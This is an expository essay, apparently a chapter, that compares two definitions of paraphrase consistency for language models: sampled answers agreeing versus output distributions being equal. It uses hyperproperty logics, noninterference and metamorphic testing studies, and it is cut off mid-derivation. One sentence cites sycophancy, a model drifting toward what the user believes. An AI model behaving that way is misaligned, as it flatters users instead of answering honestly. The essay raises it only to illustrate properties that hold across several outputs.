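# Trace-Pair Agreement and Distributional Equality: Two Definitions of Consistency for Language Models

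## What it means for a language model to be consistent

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People who ask one questions usually want it to be consistent, meaning roughly that rewording a question should not change the answer. But a language model produces its answers by a partly random procedure, so even the same question can get different answers on different occasions. "The answer did not change" can therefore mean either that the particular answers given to the two wordings match, or that each possible answer is as likely with one wording as with the other. Either can be true without the other, and which one a person means affects what counts as a failure and how to look for it.

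### From a prompt to an output distribution

A language model takes in a prompt, which is the text a user gives it. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes them one at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. This random pick is called sampling. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that ends the text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, treats sampling as the unsurprising part of why ChatGPT gives different results for the same question.

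A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. According to Real Python's glossary, the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "Yes" with probability 80% and "No" with probability 20%, odds of four to one. At temperature 0.5 the odds square to sixteen to one, and "Yes" rises to 94%. At temperature 2 they shrink to two to one, and "Yes" drops to 67%. At temperature zero the model takes the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In principle each prompt then has exactly one output, though commercial services still vary a little.

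Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still defines temperature in its glossary as the control on randomness. But according to Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so outside users of those models can't make sampling less random by lowering the temperature.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose the first token after a yes/no question is "Yes" with probability 0.7, and the model then adds a full stop and ends the text with probability 0.6. The output "Yes." has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the remaining 0.28 is spread over longer texts that begin with "Yes", such as those that go on to give reasons. The output distribution is the probability of every possible output for a given model, prompt and set of sampling settings.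 These determine the distribution completely before any sampling begins, although long texts have too many possibilities to list. Each response a user receives is one draw from this distribution.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) gives an illustration in which a model receives the same legal question 20 times and finds for one party 14 times and for the other 6 times. Someone who asked only once would get a verdict with no sign that the model gives the opposite one in nearly a third of calls. The minority verdicts are hard to dismiss as slips, because a legal expert reviewed, for the paper, pairs of opposed answers from the same model to the same question and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The best description of the model's position on such a case is a split of about 70 to 30, though 20 calls are only enough to estimate the split to within about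 ten percentage points.

### Two wordings of one question

A paraphrase is a prompt that asks the same thing as another in different words. Law offers an example, because American judges have begun to ask chatbots what ordinary words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a federal court had to interpret "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) turns the case into a yes/no question. John's insurance covers claims arising from his landscaping work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, the family's daughter is later injured, and the family sues. Is John covered, going by how ordinary speakers understand "landscaping"?

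The researchers asked 15 models whether John was covered in each of 138 insurance scenarios, wording the question in nine forms. The plainest form ended in "yes or no?" and the one closest to it ended in "no or yes?". Others asked whether the model agreed that John was covered, offered the two verdicts as options A and B, or added a "not". When the question contained "not", answering "no" meant that John was covered, so the researchers compared the verdicts rather than the literal answers. All nine forms produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model.

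That figure deserves somewhat less weight because many of the models were small, several were not trained to follow instructions, and all are now old. Also, one of the nine forms asks whether the model disagrees that John is *not* covered, which is hard for people too. But even without the four forms that caused most of the disagreement, verdicts on the other five were unanimous for only a third of the items.

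Using one good wording for every question does not seem to solve the problem of sensitivity to phrasing, because a wording that helps with one question can hurt with another. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that tests ways of training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, Sadrieh (2026) traced on average 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example.

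### Requirements that no single run can violate

In formal verification, the field of proving properties of programs, a trace is the record of one run of a system. For a language model, a trace is one output, meaning one complete text sampled for one prompt. Many requirements apply to each trace separately. For example, if a model must never print a customer's card number, a single output containing a card number is enough to prove that the model breaks the rule.

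Suppose a company promises customers that its website's average response time is under one second, and a customer waits nine seconds. That visit alone doesn't show that the company broke its promise, because the others may have been quick. As the software writer Wayne points out in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, the company can dismiss any slow run as an outlier. The promise is still meaningful, since the website either keeps it or doesn't, but no single run can violate it.

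Requirements of this sort are hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, which amounts to a list of acceptable systems. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives this definition and uses mean response time over all executions as one of its examples. Strictly, ordinary properties are a special case, but people generally use the word for requirements that concern runs taken together. Security researchers had encountered such requirements long before the name appeared in 2008, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025). The standard logics for specifying programs could not express many of them because they refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014)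 introduced new logics that refer to several.

Some hyperproperties are easier to refute than others. Wayne's main example requires every run of a program to end with the same result, whatever the program does internally. One run can never refute this, but two runs with different results do. A requirement on average response time is harder to refute, because even two hundred visits don't settle the average if many more have not been observed. Consistency in language models comes in both kinds. A single mismatched pair of answers refutes the requirement that answers to two wordings always match, but not the requirement that both wordings give "yes" the same probability, which, like the average, can't be settled by a few observations.

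Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the training of language models in *Position*. They argue that the usual training objectives score each output separately, while many of the properties people want from a model are relations between several outputs. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to drift towards whatever the user seems to believe. Each sycophantic reply may seem sensible on its own, and the fault shows only when someone compares replies to users with different beliefs.

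### One word, several definitions

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers devise a definition to fit their project, some use a very broad one and some leave the term undefined, and the resulting definitions "sometimes even contradict each other". The survey groups the requirement about paraphrase, that a model treat texts with the same meaning the same way, with requirements that it reverse its verdict when a statement is negated, keep its moral values steady across situations, and write summaries that stay true to their sources.

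The narrower term "self-consistency" also has several meanings. Pres and colleagues use it for the whole family of relations between a model's outputs. Novikova and colleagues report that it is also used to mean that similar inputs lead to similar explanations. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), it refers to a technique for improving accuracy, in which the model samples several different lines of reasoning for the same problem.

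For someone who only wants to know whether rewording changes the answer, most of this falls away and three senses remain.

The first kind of consistency is agreement across wordings. The usual test rewords a question several times, collects an answer to each version and counts how many match. Researchers often turn sampling off for this test. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* defines paraphrase consistency as the share of rewordings that produce the most common answer, and uses greedy decoding throughout so that any remaining variation must come from the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives the same reason for decoding deterministically. The design is clean, but few users encounter a model with sampling off, and outsiders can't turn it off where the provider has fixed the temperature.

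The second kind of consistency is agreement across repeated runs of the same prompt, where only the sampling varies. In the legal study with the 14 to 6 split, a model counts as unstable on a question if even one of the 20 calls gives a different answer. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) also tests repeated runs, examining how models' analyses of the same customer feedback change from one run to the next. Novikova and colleagues call the first kind of test input-based sampling and the second output-based sampling. They warn that in output-based sampling, a high temperature forces the model to choose tokens it would normally avoid, and so may make it look more inconsistent than it is.

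The third is equality of distributions, which the survey does not list. It compares the probabilities behind the answers, not the sampled answers. The difference is usually measured by a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) treats high divergence between paraphrases as a lack of consistency. Sadrieh describes a family of training methods, called "consistency regularization", that penalize a model for divergence between its output distributions for two phrasings of the same example. Purushothama and colleagues measured their nine forms by both the verdicts and the distance between the probabilities.

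Some papers distinguish between these senses of consistency. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses two terms from laboratory science. Repeatability is how similar the answers are when the same prompt is given several times, and reproducibility is how similar they are when the question is worded in five different ways. More often, papers combine the two senses. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, defines a consistent model as one that gives similar outputs for inputs with the same meaning and also behaves stably under random sampling. One of the scores it lists, the consistency rate, pools predictions from settings that may differ in the prompt or in the random seed, the number that determines the random picks. A low score could mean that the model is sensitive to wording, but it could equally mean that its answers would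 vary between samples under any wording.

### The two requirements

Take the trampoline question in its two plainest forms, one ending in "yes or no?" and the other in "no or yes?".

Trace-pair agreement requires that an answer sampled for the first form match an answer sampled for the second, either always or with at least a stated probability.

Distributional equality is the requirement that the probability of "yes" be the same for both forms, either exactly or within a stated tolerance.

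Agreement across repeated runs is the special case of trace-pair agreement in which both forms are the same prompt, so it needs no third definition. If a model is nearly certain of its answer, it hardly matters which of the two requirements is used. For example, if it answers "yes" 99% of the time to both forms, the probabilities are equal and two sampled answers match about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the model answers "yes" half the time to each form. It satisfies distributional equality exactly, because rewording doesn't change the probability of either answer. But a user who asks once in each form gets one "yes" and one "no" half the time, so trace-pair agreement fails for any required probability above one half. Rewording doesn't cause these contradictions, since the user would see just as many by asking the first form twice.

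## Requiring sampled answers to agree

Trace-pair agreement counts every contradiction between sampled answers as a failure, even one that the rewording did not cause. Its strict form requires every output the model could give to one wording to match every output it could give to the other. Its probabilistic form only limits how often two sampled outputs may fail to match.

### The strict form

HyperLTL, one of the logics that Clarkson and colleagues introduced for hyperproperties, can express the strict form in one line. It adds the quantifiers "for all traces" (∀π) and "for some trace" (∃π) to an older logic for single runs. The strict form needs two universal quantifiers:

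∀π. ∀π′. question(π) = question(π′) → answer(π) = answer(π′)

Here π and π′ stand for any two runs of the model, question(π) is the meaning of the prompt in run π, and answer(π) is the meaning of the output. Any two runs with the same question must give the same answer. HyperLTL compares runs only through labels, so someone must first label each prompt with its question and each output with its answer. Labeling outputs is easy for yes/no verdicts but hard for essays.

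The formula contains no probabilities, which Clarkson and colleagues left to future work. An answer that the model gives once in a million calls therefore counts as much as its usual answer. This is a severe condition for language models, because converting scores into probabilities at any temperature above zero gives every token a nonzero chance. Every text is then a possible output for every prompt, so a model that samples from its full vocabulary fails the strict form on any question that has two different answers.

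The strict form can still hold at temperature zero, or where the software discards unlikely tokens before the random pick. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 97% for both wordings of the trampoline question and the software drops every token below 5%, "yes" is the only possible verdict for either wording, so the verdicts always match.

### An idea from computer security

The formula has the same form as noninterference, an older requirement for keeping information secret. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea to computer security. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains it in terms of domains, which are parts of a system with their own security level. One domain does not interfere with another if no action in the first can affect what is later visible in the second. For example, if deleting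 every command from high-clearance users would change nothing on the screens of low-clearance users, the low-clearance users can learn nothing about those commands.

That definition covers only deterministic systems. Many programs run several threads at once in an order decided by a scheduler, so the same inputs can lead to different results. Zdancewic and Myers (2003) show in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* that, for such programs, it is too weak to require only that every result possible with one secret also be possible with any other. In their example, one thread writes "true" to a public variable, another writes "false", and a third copies a secret bit into it. The variable can end up true or false whatever the secret is, so the program meets the requirement. But the last write sets the final value, so if the scheduler picks the order at random, the variable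 ends up equal to the secret two times in three. Anyone who watches enough runs can work out the secret.

Zdancewic and Myers instead adopt observational determinism, which McLean and Roscoe had proposed earlier. Two runs that start in states a low-clearance observer can't tell apart must keep looking the same to that observer. The threads may still run in varying order, as long as this doesn't change what the observer sees. Clarkson and colleagues wrote this requirement in HyperLTL with two universal quantifiers, and the strict form of agreement follows their formula. The question's meaning replaces the public input, the wording replaces the secret, and the answer's meaning replaces the public output. Someone who knows only what the question and answer meant should be unable to work out which wording the user chose.

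The weak repair is even weaker for language models than for threads. A language model can output any text for any prompt, so any two prompts satisfy this repair, even if the model answers "yes" to one 99% of the time and "no" to its paraphrase 99% of the time.

The analogy has limits. Leaking the wording of the user's question matters only as a sign that the answer depended on the wrong thing. A programmer can also declare exactly which variables are secret, but the line between a question's wording and its meaning is often unclear. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that small differences in vocabulary, context or culture can justify a different answer. The requirement raises false alarms if it ignores such differences and misses real failures if it exempts too many pairs.

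A similar problem arises in security, where a password checker has to reveal whether the password was right, which is a fact about a secret. Clarkson and colleagues handle this by adding a condition to the formula's premise, so that it compares only runs in which the password check had the same result. Similarly, if a nurse and a child should get different answers to the same medical question, the premise of a consistency formula can require that the two askers have similar expertise.

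### What the theory of hyperproperties adds

A safety property forbids a bad event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea from ordinary properties to hyperproperties by letting the bad event be a finite set of partial runs. For observational determinism, the bad event is a pair of runs that look the same to the observer at first and then diverge. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements 2-safety because two runs are always enough to show a violation. The strict form of agreement is also a 2-safety requirement.

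They also prove that a 2-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety requirement on two copies of the system running side by side. A tester can therefore treat two calls to a language model as a single run and pass or fail each pair.

A system that meets a safety hyperproperty still meets it after losing some of its possible behaviours. So if the strict form holds at some sampling setting, it also holds at a narrower setting that allows only some of the same outputs. Some other hyperproperties can stop holding when behaviours are removed. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that prints 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if the programmer removes the first two options, the program always prints the secret.

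The probabilistic form is fragile in a similar way. If a model answers "yes" 51% of the time to one wording and 49% of the time to the other, answers sampled for the two wordings match about half the time. At temperature zero, the model always answers "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second, so the answers never match.

No finite number of mismatches strictly refutes the probabilistic form either, because they could all be due to chance. A tester can only show that a violation is very likely. The same is true of a limit on mean response time, which Clarkson and Schneider put in a class called hyperliveness.

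### Every prompt asks the same thing as itself

The strict form appears to concern only rewording, but it also forbids the model to give different answers to the same prompt:

1. The formula covers any two runs whose prompts ask the same thing.
2. A prompt asks the same thing as itself, so the formula covers two runs of a single prompt.
3. The outputs of those two runs must therefore give the same answer.
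4. This holds for every pair of possible outputs, so each prompt has only one possible answer, although the model may phrase it in different ways.

This requirement makes a model deterministic up to meaning. This is usually true even if the requirement covers only pairs of different wordings. Any two possible outputs for one wording must both match every possible output for another, so they must also give the same answer as each other. The argument fails only if matching is not transitive, meaning that two outputs can each match a third without matching each other. This can happen when a program counts two texts as a match because their similarity score exceeds a threshold.

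The model that found for one party in 14 of 20 calls therefore fails the strict form on that legal question, even without any rewording. In some applications, it should fail. But Clarkson and Schneider point out that visible randomness can be harmless in a secure system, for example when a scheduler makes arbitrary choices that no secret can influence. Sampling may be similarly harmless if the wording doesn't affect the odds of each answer. The strict form doesn't allow this exception, which is one reason to consider comparing distributions instead.

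### The probabilistic form

The probabilistic form requires an agreement probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable rate of mismatches. Suppose a yes/no question gets "yes" with probability p in one wording and q in the other. Two answers sampled independently, one from each wording, match if both are "yes" or both are "no", so the agreement probability is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the model would pass with ε = 0.3 and fail with ε = 0.2.

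HyperLTL can't state this, but a later logic can. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperPCTL*, which applies to Markov chains, systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. A language model fits this description if each state is the text so far and each sampled token leads to the next state. HyperPCTL* has an operator that draws two runs independently and gives the probability that they satisfy some relation. The basic form of the requirement is:

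ℙ^(π₁, π₂)( answer(π₁) = answer(π₂) ) ≥ 1 − ε

The formula still has to specify that π₁ answers one wording, x, and π₂ answers the other, y. In HyperPCTL* both runs normally start from the same initial state, so the first step can pick one of the two prompts with equal probability. The statement "if π₁ is on x and π₂ is on y, then the answers match" is also true whenever its condition is false, which happens three times in four. Putting this statement inside the operator therefore gives 3/4 + a/4, where a is the true agreement probability, so a model whose answers never matched would score 75%.

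To correct for this, we divide the probability that the runs are on x and y and also match by the probability that they are on x and y, which gives (a/4) ÷ (1/4) = a. Wang and colleagues use a similar ratio to express conditional probabilities in their treatment of causation.

HyperPCTL* can also express requirements in which the runs are drawn one after the other. Suppose both wordings get "yes" 90% of the time, so that their answers agree 82% of the time. Nine users in ten receive "yes", which the other wording would repeat 90% of the time. The tenth receives "no", which the other wording would repeat only 10% of the time. These wordings fail a plain requirement of 90% agreement, but they meet the sequential requirement that at least 90% of users receive an answer the other wording would repeat at least 90% of the time. The sequential requirement seems closer to what matters to someone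 who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it.

As with the strict form, a prompt counts as a wording of itself unless the definition excludes that case. If it does count, requiring 95% agreement means that a yes/no question must get its usual answer about 97% of the time.

### ParaRel and the practice of comparing pairs

Before ChatGPT, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark that compares the answers of BERT and similar fill-in-the-blank models across different wordings of the same fact. A consistent model should name the same network for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, or about nine wordings for each kind. The researchers scored consistency only on kinds of fact with a single right answer,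 because a model can name Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence and Bulgaria in another without contradicting itself.

Their measure is the share of all pairs of wordings that produce the same answer, so nine wordings give 36 pairs. This is stricter than taking the share of wordings that give the most common answer. If eight of nine wordings agree, that share is 89%, but only 28 of the 36 pairs match, or 78%. The best model, BERT-large, reached 61%, even though the researchers had limited its choices to plausible answers. A baseline that always named the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent but only 23% accurate, so high consistency does not imply high accuracy.

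*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) improved the ParaRel benchmark and kept the idea that a consistent model's answers don't vary with the paraphrase. ParaRel took each model's top-ranked answer without sampling, so any mismatch came from the wording, and a strict test of agreement was the natural choice. The same test is harder to interpret when the model samples its answers.

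### Metamorphic testing

Software testers call checks of this form metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in 1998 to get around the oracle problem, which is that testers often can't say what a program's correct output is. Meta, NASA and Google have since used it. The tester picks a relation that should hold between outputs, changes the input to match and checks whether the relation holds. For instance, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for a number and its negative, and a tester can check this without knowing any squares. The same relation can be used to test millions of inputs.

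*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), for example, tests whether AI systems that process documents give different results when only the format of the input changes.

The usual test for language models runs a prompt and a variant once each and compares the two outputs. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a tool that does this. In the paper's example, GPT-4o reads a passage stating that glaciers form in an area called a cirque. The model has to say what geological features glaciers form, using only the passage, or answer "unknown" if it can't tell. It answers "unknown", but after the tool inserts extra spaces into the input, it answers "cirque", which the researchers count as wrong. The tool reports a failure because the two answers differ, so the test doesn't require a known correct answer.

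The study behind the tool is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). The researchers searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations and implemented 36 of them. They used these to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, covering question answering, logical inference, sentiment analysis and the extraction of relations from text. On average 18% of tests failed. GPT-4 failed 14% and Hermes 2 failed 21%. All three models are now old, so these rates probably don't describe current ones.

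The average also combines very different tests. For some relations, the answer should change, such as the one that swaps the two people in a statement like "A is B's parent". Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Paraphrasing the input, the relation closest to the subject here, had a failure rate of 17%.

The researchers then examined more than 900 of the failures by hand and judged 62% to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered too much or too little, as when a simulated typo turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from comparing the outputs, as when the software treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers.

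Agreement also missed many errors. In about 27% of tests the relation held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong.

### Wording or chance?

A more basic objection is that one pair of outputs can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of sampling. Zheng and colleagues note in their survey that a mismatch may reveal a defect or may be ordinary random variation, and that many studies run each test only once or a few times. A match can be just as misleading. If one wording gets "yes" 90% of the time and the other 50%, a single pair of answers matches half the time, which hides the large difference between the wordings.

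Cho and colleagues addressed the first of these problems by running 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that unstable results, which testers call flakiness, are not a major concern.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, which is a lot of instability for tests that had already failed once. To limit computation, the researchers repeated only the tests that had failed, so they could not count the unstable pairs that happened to match the first time.

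The tests that failed in all ten runs are better evidence that the change to the input made a difference. If two wordings had the same chance of "yes", independent answers would differ at most half the time, so nine more mismatches in a row after the first would occur in fewer than one in 500 cases. But a persistent failure may also mean that the variant was faulty. Among the failures the researchers checked by hand, 46% of those with a faulty variant occurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real failures.

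The most useful evidence of how often outputs disagree by chance comes from one of the researchers' 36 relations, which leaves the input unchanged. It failed 10% of the time, as did relations that change the input's tense or capitalization. Paraphrases failed 17% of the time, which suggests that more than half of those mismatches would have occurred without any paraphrasing. This comparison is rough because the mix of tasks differs between relations.

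We can answer the objection by using many pairs instead of drawing a conclusion from one. Many pairs give an estimate of the agreement probability, which is what the probabilistic form is about. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) similarly measures how likely a model is to be right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both, and estimates how much of the variation in correctness comes from paraphrasing.

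The meaning of a measured rate depends on how the tester collects the pairs. Sampling one pair for each of a thousand questions estimates the average agreement across questions. An average failure rate of 18% could mean that 18% of questions always fail, or that every question fails 18% of the time. Only repeated sampling of the same two prompts can distinguish these cases, and more precise estimates require more samples.

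Testers also need something to compare an agreement rate with. A rate of 50% on a yes/no question is poor for the user, whatever the cause. But if one wording gets "yes" half the time, the probability of agreement is 50% whether the other wording gets "yes" always, never or half the time. Asking each wording twice would separate "half the time" from the other two cases, but it wouldn't separate "always" from "never", because both give the same answer every time. The tester also has to look at how often each answer occurs.

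## Requiring output distributions to match

Distributional equality concerns only how often each answer occurs. Take two wordings, x and y, of one question. The model meets the requirement if, for every possible answer a,

P(a | x) = P(a | y)

where P(a | x) is the probability that the model answers a when the prompt is x. Any prompt has the same distribution as itself, so variation between repeated runs of one prompt never counts as a failure.

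Wang and colleagues give a formula in HyperPCTL* for programs with a secret input, and it carries over directly to two wordings:

ℙ^πₓ( answer(πₓ) = a ) = ℙ^πᵧ( answer(πᵧ) = a )

Unlike the formula for trace-pair agreement, this one has two probability operators. Each is taken over one run, and the formula compares the two resulting probabilities, so it never compares an answer to x with an answer to y.

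### Keeping the randomness and comparing the odds

Zdancewic and Myers dealt with leaks in multi-threaded programs by forbidding any randomness that a low-clearance observer could see. Probabilistic noninterference, which Gray formulated in the early 1990s, allows the randomness but requires every visible result to have the same probability whatever the secret is. Volpano and Smith, and later Sabelfeld and Sands, developed type systems for checking this property, according to *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020). A type system is a set of rules that can establish the property from a program's text without running it.

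*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) illustrates the idea with a two-threaded program. The first thread counts a secret number h down to zero and then sets a public variable l to 2. The second thread only sets l to 1. At each step a scheduler picks one of the threads with equal probability, and the last assignment determines the final value of l.

For each unit of h, the first thread takes one step to test whether h is above zero and another to subtract 1. The final test and the assignment take one step each, for a total of 2h + 2. The program ends with l = 1 only if the first thread finishes before the second takes its single step, so the scheduler must pick the first thread 2h + 2 times in a row. This has probability (1/2)^(2h+2).

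| Secret h | Program ends with l = 1 | Program ends with l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 4,095/4,096 |

(The paper itself gives 1/4,096 for both final values when h is 1, which is a misprint.)

Either final value is possible whatever the secret h is, so one run proves nothing about h. But someone who runs the program many times and sees it end with 1 about a quarter of the time can conclude that h is 0. Similarly, how often a model answers "yes" can reveal the user's wording.

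Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic, HyperPCTL, refers to starting states (σ and σ′) rather than to runs. Their formula for this program is:

∀σ. ∀σ′. h(σ) ≠ h(σ′) ⇒ ℙ(◇ l(σ) = 1) = ℙ(◇ l(σ′) = 1) ∧ ℙ(◇ l(σ) = 2) = ℙ(◇ l(σ′) = 2)

The symbol ◇ means "at some point". Both threads always make their assignments, so in every run l equals 1 at some point and 2 at some point. Taken literally, the formula is therefore true of the leaky program. It expresses the intended requirement only if ◇ refers to the value of l when the program ends. The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to count every text that contains the word "yes" as a "yes" answer.

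For a language model, each starting state is a prompt. The condition h(σ) ≠ h(σ′) becomes "σ and σ′ express the same question". The formula needs one equation for each possible answer, and the answer is read from the finished text.

### Two logics from 2026

HyperPCTL covers only secrets that the system has from the start. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, point out that Gray's original requirement was stronger. It concerned systems that receive new inputs at every step. Once an observer knows the public inputs and outputs so far, learning the secret inputs as well must not change the probability of the next output. Their logic, DTL, expresses this with conditional probabilities:

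ℙ( □( ℙ(○o | [h, l, o]) = ℙ(○o | [l, o]) ) ) = 1

Here h is the secret input, l the public input and o the public output. The brackets mean "given the history of these variables so far", ○ means "at the next step" and □ means "at every step". The outer part requires the equality to hold with probability 1.

A system can hide its initial secret perfectly and still leak secrets that arrive later. This distinction doesn't matter for a single prompt, because the whole wording arrives before the model writes anything. It could matter in a conversation, where a model's answers might not depend on how the user phrased the first question but still depend on the phrasing of a follow-up.

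For a single prompt, a simpler DTL formula is enough. Let q be the question, w the wording, and "yes" a label that only finished texts with that answer carry:

ℙ( ○( ℙ(◇yes | [q, w]) = ℙ(◇yes | [q]) ) ) = 1

The first ○ skips the step at which the prompt arrives. After that, the probability of a "yes" given the question must not change when the wording is also known. Suppose one wording gets "yes" 90% of the time, the other gets it 80% of the time, and users choose between them equally often. The probability of "yes" is 85% given only the question, but 90% or 80% given the wording too, so the model fails the requirement.

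Carelli and Finkbeiner treat encryption similarly. A cipher has perfect indistinguishability if any two messages give each ciphertext the same probability. They express this by choosing the message at random and requiring the ciphertext to be statistically independent of it.

They also prove that a computer can check formulas of this kind in time that grows polynomially with the number of states in the system. But a language model has a separate state for every partial text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2,500 different texts of 500 tokens, so testers have to estimate the probabilities from samples.

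Quantitative Hyper-Logic, or QHL, suits this better. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, designed it so that a formula has a numerical value, which their software estimates by running the system many times. The symbol 𝔼 takes an average over runs, and a condition attached to it restricts the average to runs that match the condition. One of their examples compares a program's outputs under two secret inputs. With two prompts in place of the secrets, it becomes:

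| 𝔼 π₁∼x. yes(π₁) − 𝔼 π₂∼y. yes(π₂) | ≤ ε

The function yes(π) is 1 if run π ends with the answer "yes" and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of "yes". The first average covers only runs with prompt x and the second only runs with prompt y. The software normally has to discard runs that don't match the condition, but someone testing a language model can send the required prompt directly.

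In the original example with 50 threads, the probability of a particular output differed by about 0.15 between the two secrets. The tolerance ε was 0.01, so the program failed. Ahmadian and Torfah's method also reports the size of the difference, whereas Wang and colleagues' hypothesis tests only return a verdict.

The general formula for probabilistic noninterference in the main text of the QHL paper is less useful because it can compare the probabilities of different answers. It takes two runs and compares how often fresh runs match each one's output. Suppose both wordings get "yes" 70% of the time. If the first run answers "yes" and the second "no", the formula compares 0.7 with 0.3 and gives a difference of 0.4, although the distributions are identical. It can also miss a real difference. If one wording always gets "yes", the other always gets "no", and the two wordings are equally common,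 fresh runs match each answer half the time and the formula gives zero. Comparing the probability of the same answer under both prompts avoids both errors.

### Next token, whole text or final answer

The formulas so far apply to final answers, but testers can also require equal probabilities for whole texts or single tokens.

The strictest version, equality of whole texts, requires every exact text to have the same probability with both prompts. If a model always replies "Yes." to one wording and "Yes, he is covered." to the other, the two distributions don't overlap, even though the answer is the same. This seems too strict for most purposes, since a formally worded question may reasonably get a more formal reply.

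Next-token equality means that the two wordings give the same probabilities for the token at a single position. If this holds after every possible partial text, whole texts also have equal probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Equality at the first position alone is much weaker, since a model might begin every reply to either wording with "The" and then reach opposite conclusions.

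Equality of final answers requires each answer to have the same total probability, summed over all the texts that give it. Equality of whole texts implies this, but final answers can match even when whole texts don't. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give an example in which a system can reach a goal from either of two starting states. From one, it goes straight to the goal with probability 0.4, or moves with probability 0.2 to a state from which it reaches the goal with probability 0.2. From the other, it goes straight to the goal with probability 0.3, or moves with probability 0.7 to a state from which it again reaches the goal with probability 0.2. The first steps have different probabilities, but the total probability of reaching the goal is the same, since 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

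A user who wants to know whether John is covered cares about the final answer. As with trace-pair agreement, someone must label each text with its answer before the answers can be compared.

### How small differences between tokens add up

Next-token probabilities are often the easiest to compare, because a model computes them anyway. But small differences at each token can add up to a large one over a long text.

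The usual measure here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a yes/no answer, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

The total variation distance between whole texts is at most the sum, over all positions, of the expected distance between next-token distributions:

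TV(whole texts) ≤ 𝔼[TV₁] + 𝔼[TV₂] + … + 𝔼[TVₙ]

Here n is the maximum length, and TVₜ is the distance between the two next-token distributions at position t, given the same preceding tokens. The expectation is over preceding tokens that the model generates in response to x. To estimate the sum, a tester can sample responses to x, place each one after y, and compare the model's next-token probabilities after x and after y at every position.

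The bound follows from switching prompts partway through a text:

1. Let Hₜ be the distribution of texts in which the model writes the first t tokens in response to x and the rest as if the prompt had been y. Then H₀ is the distribution for y, and Hₙ is the distribution for x.
2. Hₜ₋₁ and Hₜ follow the same prompt at every position except position t. The distance between them is therefore the expected next-token distance at that position, 𝔼[TVₜ].
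3. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from H₀ to Hₙ is at most the sum of the n small steps between them.

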